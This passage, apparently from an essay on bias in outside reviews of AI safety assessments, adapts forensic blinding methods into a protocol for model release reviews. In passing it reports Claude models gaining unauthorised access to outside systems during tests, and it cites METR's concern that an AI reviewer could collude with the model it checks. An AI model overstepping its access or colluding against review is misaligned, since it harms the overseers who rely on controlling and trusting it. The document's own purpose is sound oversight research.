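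AISI recorded its observations in the August report before Anthropic published an interpretation of them, which protects those observations from anchoring on the later assessment. The two October documents were published on the same day, so readers couldn't see one before the other, but the shared date doesn't show whether either group had read the other's draft.

Anthropic also gave its interpretation first after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company disclosed three such incidents on July 30 and published its own assessment of four on September 9. METR was still investigating in October. Its investigators will have the transcripts, but they will also have read the company's explanation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result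 of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The critic adds that the company later backed away from this explanation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the matter could have been handled better. By then, any likely outside reviewer could have heard the original explanation.

### AI systems that check safety assessments

Developers increasingly use AI to examine evidence when there is too much for people to read. For the 2026 sabotage report, Anthropic used a language model to scan its training environments for signs that they rewarded power-seeking. The scan failed on 4% of the environments, and employees did a basic check of those. METR recommended that important reviews of this kind use several different language models and have people verify the results, because a single model could miss something important or even collude with the model under review.

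A gap in a developer's search for incidents can affect everyone who relies on the results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three hacking incidents but missed a set of relevant transcripts. Anthropic discovered that set in August while assembling material for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

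When METR reviewed the risks from Opus 4.6 in March and May, Anthropic did not know that an incident involving an early version of the model had already happened. Knowing about it might not have changed either verdict, but the case shows how a reviewer can share a developer's error without any anchoring, because both are working from the same incomplete evidence. Having to hand the evidence to someone else helped, whereas a sealed rating would not have.

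Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also contains Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer won't tire of reading long documents, and it may spot contradictions that people miss. But it sees the assessment's conclusion from the start. In the medical experiments, AI models that had seen a clinician's answer produced lists much closer to that answer than models that had seen only the case did. If Claude behaves similarly with safety assessments, its agreement with Anthropic adds little evidence. Claude is also a product of the training that the assessment is about, so it might share any blind spots the training created.

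An AI system, or several unrelated ones working separately, could instead read the evidence without seeing the company's conclusion. This is much cheaper than recruiting more experts, although models trained on similar data may still make similar mistakes.

Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, asked how confident someone should be in an argument that a model was unable to help with serious cyberattacks. The argument was a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, in which a main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on evidence. The researchers found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, although trying to do so could improve the argument. They proposed a Delphi procedure in which language models act as all the panellists, to make the ratings of the lowest-level claims easier to reproduce and inspect.

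Reproducibility is a reasonable goal, since two human panels might give very different ratings and leave no record of why, but reproducible ratings can still be wrong. If nine panellists are copies of one model and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, by the earlier formula they are worth about 1.1 independent judges. Anonymity doesn't help, because they have no reputations to protect, and another round of feedback could make them agree more without adding knowledge.

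A safety case is also a recommendation. Its main claim is that the system is safe, and every panellist, human or artificial, reads the supporting claims as steps towards that conclusion. Small shifts in how panellists rate those claims can then add up. Suppose that the main claim depends on five supporting claims, all of which must be true, and that they would fail independently. If unanchored panellists would give each one a 90% probability of being true, the main claim's probability is 59%. If reading the developer's argument raises each rating to 95%, which would look like a trivial change on any single claim, the main claim's probability rises to 77%.

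## Ways to withhold, delay or correct for the recommendation

The simplest way to stop a developer's conclusion from influencing reviewers is not to show it to them. If they need to see it, an organiser can collect sealed estimates first, show the conclusion to only part of the panel, ask reviewers to argue against it, or try to remove its influence from their average estimate afterwards. Protection weakens roughly in that order, because methods applied later have more influence to correct.

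### Hiding the recommendation throughout

A blind reviewer sees the evidence but not the recommendation. In the running example, hiding the developer's 2% figure cuts the nine experts' typical error from 3.4 points to 2.0 and makes any agreement with the developer better evidence.

Some of the best evidence on blinding comes from firearms examiners, who judge whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case. Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) studied real casework in which a second examiner reviewed a first examiner's conclusion about the strength of the evidence. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, the two disagreed about 42.3% of conclusions when the second examiner was blind to the first's conclusion and 12.5% when the second knew it. If the two sets of cases were similar, knowing the first conclusion removed about 70% of the disagreements.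 Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, add that the effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status.

Nobody knew the true answers in these cases, so the study can't show that the blind reviews were more accurate. Some of the extra disagreement may have been noise. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time.

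A check that almost never produces disagreement can miss obvious errors. In a 2024 case in Rhode Island, three examiners matched cartridge cases from different types of gun. According to Scientific American, the markings on one had rounded corners and those on the other had square ones, which should have ruled out a match immediately. The examiners had concentrated on the few markings that lined up, and the verifiers knew the earlier conclusion.

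Hiding a conclusion also hides the knowledge that went into it. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a persistent argument that context makes forensic examiners more accurate. William Thompson tested this argument with a probability model and found that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. That is a good reason to hide a suspect's criminal record from a fingerprint examiner, but much of a developer's report is relevant. The developer might know that a broken tool caused an alarming test result, and a reviewer who is never told could go on believing the result.

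Blinding also fails if the conclusion leaks, but organisations can keep secrets from their own staff. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center slips made-up cases into the normal work of six sections, including firearms and fingerprints. Because the laboratory makes the samples, it can check the examiners' answers. An organiser of AI reviews could similarly include the test results of an older model whose dangers are now well understood.

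### Sealing a judgement before revealing the recommendation

Some information that can bias an examiner is also essential. A fingerprint examiner must look at a suspect's prints to decide whether the suspect left a print at a crime scene, but seeing them can change what the examiner sees in a blurred crime-scene print. In 2008 Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking, which delays such information until the examiner has analysed the evidence without it. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a stricter version called linear sequential unmasking.

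Laboratories that use this procedure can also appoint a case manager, who reads everything that arrives with a case but doesn't judge the evidence. The case manager removes information the examiner doesn't need, such as a confession or a colleague's opinion, and holds back information the examiner will need later.

The examiner starts with only the crime-scene print, marks its features and records a level of confidence in them. If many of these judgements are doubtful, several examiners might analyse the print separately and then agree on an analysis, still without seeing the suspect's prints. The case manager releases the suspect's prints only after this analysis, sometimes in a line-up with prints from people known to be innocent. The examiner then compares them with the crime-scene print and may revise the original analysis, but has to record every change.

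Krane and colleagues' version allowed any change as long as the examiner documented it. Dror and colleagues object that documentation makes a biased change visible without preventing it. They suggest limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add to their analysis but not delete from it. The rule could also depend on confidence. Examiners could revise a tentative judgement fairly freely, but changing a confident one would require blind review by a colleague or be forbidden. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made a mistaken identification had made substantial revisions after seeing the reference print.

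When a reviewer in an AI review wants to change a confident judgement, the case manager could arrange a blind review by giving a colleague the developer's new evidence without the developer's rating and asking whether that evidence justifies the change. This would work better than banning such changes, because a developer's explanation might rightly overturn a confident judgement.

An expanded version of the method, which also applies beyond visual comparisons, ranks each piece of information by how strongly it could bias the examiner, its objectivity and its relevance to the task. In Quigley-McBride and colleagues' five-point ratings, another examiner's decision scores 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance, while the crime-scene sample scores 1 for both. In an AI review, the developer's risk rating resembles the other examiner's decision, and the raw test results resemble the sample.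 The developer's argument is relevant but biasing, so reviewers should see it late in the review.

There is little direct evidence that the full procedure makes conclusions more accurate. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory moved towards a more linear approach after the Mayfield error. But according to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, Quigley-McBride was still looking for laboratories to test how effective the worksheet was. Scurich and Albright, who want laboratories to abandon non-blind verification, say that blind verification urgently needs more research.

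Experts may also disagree about the right order. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in a fictional abuse case. The researchers thought the method implied watching the recorded interview first, then reading the transcript and finally the suspect's statement. Only 31% chose that order, while 37% wanted to read the transcript before watching the recording, with the suspect's statement still last. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, and others feared that the child's emotions would sway them. A case manager faces the same sort of choice, and a bad choice would affect every reviewer.

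Another drawback of sealing is that people who have committed to an answer are often reluctant to revise it, as the veterinary radiologists were. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students playing jurors gave a tentative verdict, which then affected their final one. Reviewers may therefore give a good argument from the developer too little weight in their final ratings.

The official also has to use the sealed ratings, because the protection is lost if the official sees only the final ones. If all nine experts seal their ratings, then read the 2% and move 40% of the way towards it, their final average is expected to be 6.8%, the same as if they had read the 2% before making any rating.

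### Showing the recommendation to part of the panel

Sealed estimates can't show how much experts would have moved if they had seen the recommendation first, because committing to an answer changes how people use advice. A split panel can measure this. The organiser randomly chooses some experts to see the recommendation, keeps it from the rest and compares their average estimates:

w = (blind mean − informed mean) / (blind mean − recommendation)

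In the running example, the blind mean is 10%, the informed mean is 6.8% and the recommendation is 2%, so w is (10 − 6.8)/(10 − 2), or 0.4.

A single question gives a very uncertain estimate of the recommendation's effect. With nine experts in each group, the standard error is 6/√9, or 2.0 points, for the blind mean and 3.6/√9, or 1.2 points, for the informed mean. The standard error of the gap is √(2.0² + 1.2²), or about 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.2-point gap runs from about −1.4 to 7.8 points, so the recommendation might have had no effect.

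Four similar questions would give the organiser about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Estimating w to within 0.1 would take about 18 questions. If the recommendations were typically 4 points from the blind mean instead of 8, it would take about 70, because recommendations closer to what experts already think produce less movement to measure.

Each expert should answer half of the questions before seeing the recommendation and the other half after seeing it. Otherwise one group might contain more pessimists, and asking more questions would not remove that difference. The experts who have seen the recommendation for a question also must not talk to those who haven't, since revealing it would bring the two groups' answers closer together and make the recommendation look harmless.

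Even a precise estimate of w measures only how far the recommendation moved people, and they may have had good reasons to move. To find out whether it misled them, the organiser needs questions with known answers, such as questions about older models.

Measuring the pull makes the immediate answer less accurate. If none of the eighteen experts had seen the recommendation, their average would have a typical error of 1.4 points. If nine of them have read the 2% recommendation, the expected average of all eighteen is 8.4%, with a typical error of 2.0 points. This loss of accuracy might be acceptable for an institution that runs many reviews and can use what it learns in later ones, but it makes less sense for a single urgent decision.

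### Asking reviewers to argue against it

When every available expert has already seen the recommendation, the organiser can still ask them to list reasons why it might be wrong, which psychologists call considering the opposite. If an anchor works by bringing supporting evidence to mind, recalling contrary evidence should weaken its effect.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested considering the opposite in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). Experts in a real-world setting were less influenced by an anchor when they listed arguments against it. In a second study, the effects of anchoring and of considering the opposite were additive, which suggests that the exercise offsets the anchor's influence but doesn't remove it. The researchers told people what to argue against, so the studies don't show that experts with general training in the technique would remember to use it.

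Suppose the exercise halves w in the running example, from 0.4 to 0.2. The panel's expected average rises from 6.8% to 8.4%, and its typical error falls from 3.4 points to 2.3. The exercise takes little time, requires no secrecy, and gives the official a list of objections to check.

However, asking every reviewer to argue that the developer's figure is too low could give them all a new shared error. If the developer had correctly put the probability at 10%, and this exercise added 2 points to every estimate, the panel's expected average would be 12%. Reviewers should therefore look for reasons why the figure might be too high as well as too low. Kunkler and Roy (2023), in *Reducing the impact of cognitive bias in decision making*, similarly advise forensic practitioners to consider alternative or opposite interpretations at each stage of their work.

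Reviewers can only recall evidence they have seen, so the exercise won't reveal a dangerous result that the developer left out. A reviewer who wants to please the developer can also list weak objections and then dismiss them.

### Correcting the average afterwards

Giving some experts more weight than others doesn't solve the problem if all of them have absorbed the same information. As *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out, any weight given to a forecast applies to both its shared and its private parts. Palley and Soll (2019) tried to separate the two by asking for one more number. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, they ask each person for their own estimate and for a prediction of the average estimate that everyone else will give. The simplest version of their correction, known as minimal pivoting, is

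corrected estimate = 2 × (average estimate) − (average prediction of the others' average)

It relies on people knowing which information they share. Suppose all nine experts treat the developer's 2% as shared evidence, give it a weight of 0.4, and know that the others will do the same. Their own estimates average 6.8%. An expert whose estimate is 6.8% has no better guess about what the others' private evidence shows, so this expert predicts that their average will be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6.8, or about 4.9%. The prediction is closer to 2% than the expert's own estimate is. The difference between the two shows which way the private evidence points, and the formula moves the average further in that direction:

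2 × 6.8 − 4.9 = 8.7%

This corrects 1.9 of the 3.2 points of displacement. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) sets out a fuller version for large crowds, which divides the difference by the weight people give their private evidence and by the share of people who have any. Here the weight is 0.6 and everyone has private evidence, which gives 6.8 + (6.8 − 4.88)/0.6, or exactly 10%. But an official rarely knows these quantities, and underestimating them can cause large errors. Rilling instead proposes tripling the average estimate and subtracting twice the average prediction, which gives 10.6% here.

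Rilling compared the methods on twelve datasets, including guesses about calories, grocery prices, biased coins and basketball games. Minimal pivoting had a smaller error than the plain average in all twelve, by anywhere from less than 1% to 29%. Rilling's version did best in eight. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the gains from several other refinements as mild.

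These crowds had 46 to 165 members, far more than most expert panels. In Palley and Soll's coin experiment, the correction also worked less well when the true probability was near 0% or 100%, because people's answers drifted towards 50%. This is a concern in the running example, where the true value is 10%.

The correction removes the overcounting of information that people know they share, but may not remove a bias they are unaware of. Suppose the 2% changed which test results the experts noticed, but each believes that 6.8% came from the evidence alone. They will expect colleagues with the same evidence to say about 6.8% too. Both averages are then 6.8%, so the formula changes nothing. Koehler and Beauregard's exposed students made the same kind of mistake.

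Pressure to agree could make the correction harmful. If the experts privately believe 10% but report 6.8% to avoid offending the developer, and each expects the others to be honest, their predictions of one another's estimates will average 10%. The corrected estimate is then 2 × 6.8 − 10, or 3.6%. This is further from the truth than the uncorrected average and falls below the official's 5% threshold.

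An official who has measured w with split panels can instead use the earlier formula to recover the experts' own 10%. This works whatever caused the movement and doesn't rely on the experts' self-knowledge. If the true w on this question was 0.5 and the official used 0.4, the panel's expected average would be 6% and the correction would give 8.7%, which is still much closer to the experts' own 10%. However, the official needs results from many earlier questions answered by similar experts.

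| What a panel of nine does | Typical error in the running example | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| All read the 2% first | 3.4 points | Each moves 40% of the way |
| Nobody reads it before giving the estimate used | 2.0 points | Nothing leaks |
| Four read it and five don't | 2.2 points | The official averages all nine |
| All read it and argue against it | 2.3 points | The exercise halves the pull |
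| All read it, then the official uses minimal pivoting | 2.1 points | Everyone knows how much it influenced the others |
| The same, but the experts don't notice the influence | 3.4 points | Everyone predicts an average equal to their own estimate |

In theory, the middle four procedures are almost equally accurate, but they differ more in how they can fail. Blinding depends on someone keeping the recommendation secret, and minimal pivoting depends on experts understanding an influence that people are often bad at noticing.

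### A protocol for a model release review

For most AI reviews, the best compromise is to collect sealed ratings before revealing the developer's case. Reviewers can then test the developer's argument, and the official has ratings that the argument could not have influenced. The proposed protocol below adapts the forensic procedures to the running example.

1. Before the developer runs its final tests, the official fixes the question, the rating scale and a list of evidence that every model's file must contain. The official also decides how the ratings will affect the decision, for example by requiring extra safeguards if the sealed average is above 5%.
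2. A case manager who doesn't work for the developer and won't rate the model prepares a neutral evidence file. It contains the test methods, raw scores, randomly chosen transcripts, known faults in the tests and a list of anything missing. The case manager removes risk ratings, summaries and reassuring adjectives, and a second person checks for anything left behind.
3. Reviewers declare what they already know about the developer's opinion. Working alone, they then seal a probability, a lowest and highest plausible value, their confidence and their reasons. They also predict the other reviewers' average. If they ask for more evidence, the case manager sends it to everyone.
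4. The case manager reveals the developer's argument, without its overall rating if possible, and reviewers may revise. The case manager then reveals the rating, and they may revise again.
5. For each revision, the reviewer logs the old and new numbers, the time and the reason. If a reviewer changes a confident judgement, a colleague who hasn't seen the developer's rating checks whether the new evidence supports the change.
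6. The official publishes the sealed and final ratings together, along with the reasons and the log. The developer can ask to redact dangerous technical details, but can't remove or edit a rating.

Revealing the argument before the rating helps to separate learning from deference. Suppose three of the nine reviewers have these entries in the log:

| Reviewer | Sealed | After the argument | After the rating | Reason for the change |
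|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 12% | 12% | None |
| B | 10% | 6% | 6% | Logs showed that a broken tool caused two alarming results |
| C | 9% | 9% | 5% | The developer knows its model best |
| Average | 10.3% | 9.0% | 7.7% | |

Someone else can check B's reason, and if it holds up, the other reviewers should probably lower their ratings too. C's change adds no evidence about the model, because the official already knows the developer is well informed. If the official saw only the final ratings, B's 6% and C's 5% would look like equally good support for the developer.

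The published versions of METR's reviews already show some changes over time, but its reviewers had read Anthropic's conclusion before writing the earliest version. The main addition here is a rating made before reviewers read the conclusion.

### Objections to the protocol

The choice of evidence can reveal the conclusion even if the case manager removes every rating. Scurich and Albright describe a 2023 proficiency test in which firearms examiners had to say whether any of four bullets came from a particular gun. None did, but on the three difficult bullets, 19.2% of the answers were false matches. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet must match. In real cases, the request may also suggest an answer, and some forms include an instruction to match the bullets to a named gun. An AI evidence file with forty tests of hacking and one of biological knowledge would similarly show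 where the developer expected trouble.

Fixing the list of evidence before the tests reduces this problem, because the developer can't choose evidence to suit the results. As in a line-up, the case manager could also include unlabelled results from other models, some known to be dangerous. After sealing their ratings, reviewers could guess what the developer concluded. If their guesses were much more accurate than those of people who hadn't read the file, the file would be revealing the conclusion.

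None of this can hide the developer's wish to release the model, so reviewers will guess that the developer's rating is low, though not whether it is 2% or 0.2%. Blinding can keep a specific number from influencing reviewers, but they will still expect a low one.

Another objection is that reviewers need the developer's argument in order to test it. Some of the psychologists in Otgaar and colleagues' study chose to read the suspect's statement first for a similar reason, saying it would help them think of alternative explanations. Some flaws, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence, also exist only in an argument. The protocol allows for this by giving reviewers the argument after they have sealed their ratings. Before then, they may still waste several days on a puzzle that the developer could have explained in a sentence. The case manager can pass on their factual questions,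 but has to keep statements such as "this failure is harmless" out of the replies.

The case manager's power is a more serious weakness, because a case manager who leaves out an important test or words a worrying result too mildly misleads every reviewer at once. Publishing a list of what the case manager removed, and letting the developer and outside critics challenge it after the ratings are sealed, would make such omissions and changes easier to detect.

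Split panels are hard to run because few people are qualified to review advanced AI models. With five blind experts and four informed ones, the 3.2-point gap would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. Sealing estimates needs no extra reviewers, but on very small panels it improves accuracy only slightly. Three experts who seal their estimates have a typical error of 3.5 points, compared with 3.8 points if they read the 2% figure first.

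A lone expert is more accurate after reading the developer's 2%, but sealing the expert's estimate before reading it can keep that benefit. If the expert seals an estimate of 10%, the official can combine the two numbers using weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and get the same 6.8% that the expert would have reported after reading the 2%. The official can also choose other weights, which is impossible if the expert has already mixed the two numbers in unknown proportions.

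Finding experts who know nothing about the developer's opinion may be impossible, since many follow its announcements or have worked with its staff. Kunkler and Roy recommend that forensic practitioners in a similar position record what they learned, when they learned it and how it may have affected their analysis. If reviewers did the same, one who had read only a news headline could count as less exposed than one who had commented on the developer's draft.

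Time may be the hardest constraint. Kunkler and Roy warn that formal procedures can be slow to introduce because they require considerable resources and managers' support. According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime-scene work, it is still unclear how investigators could use the expanded method there. An AI reviewer with only a few days might likewise need the developer's guidance to know where to look.

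At a minimum, a reviewer working alone can write down a probability and a few reasons before opening the developer's report. In a full ten-day review, the organiser could collect sealed ratings on the fourth day, even if nobody had finished the evidence file. Many of those ratings would have wide ranges, but reviewers could narrow them in a second sealed rating if the developer's argument arrived late.
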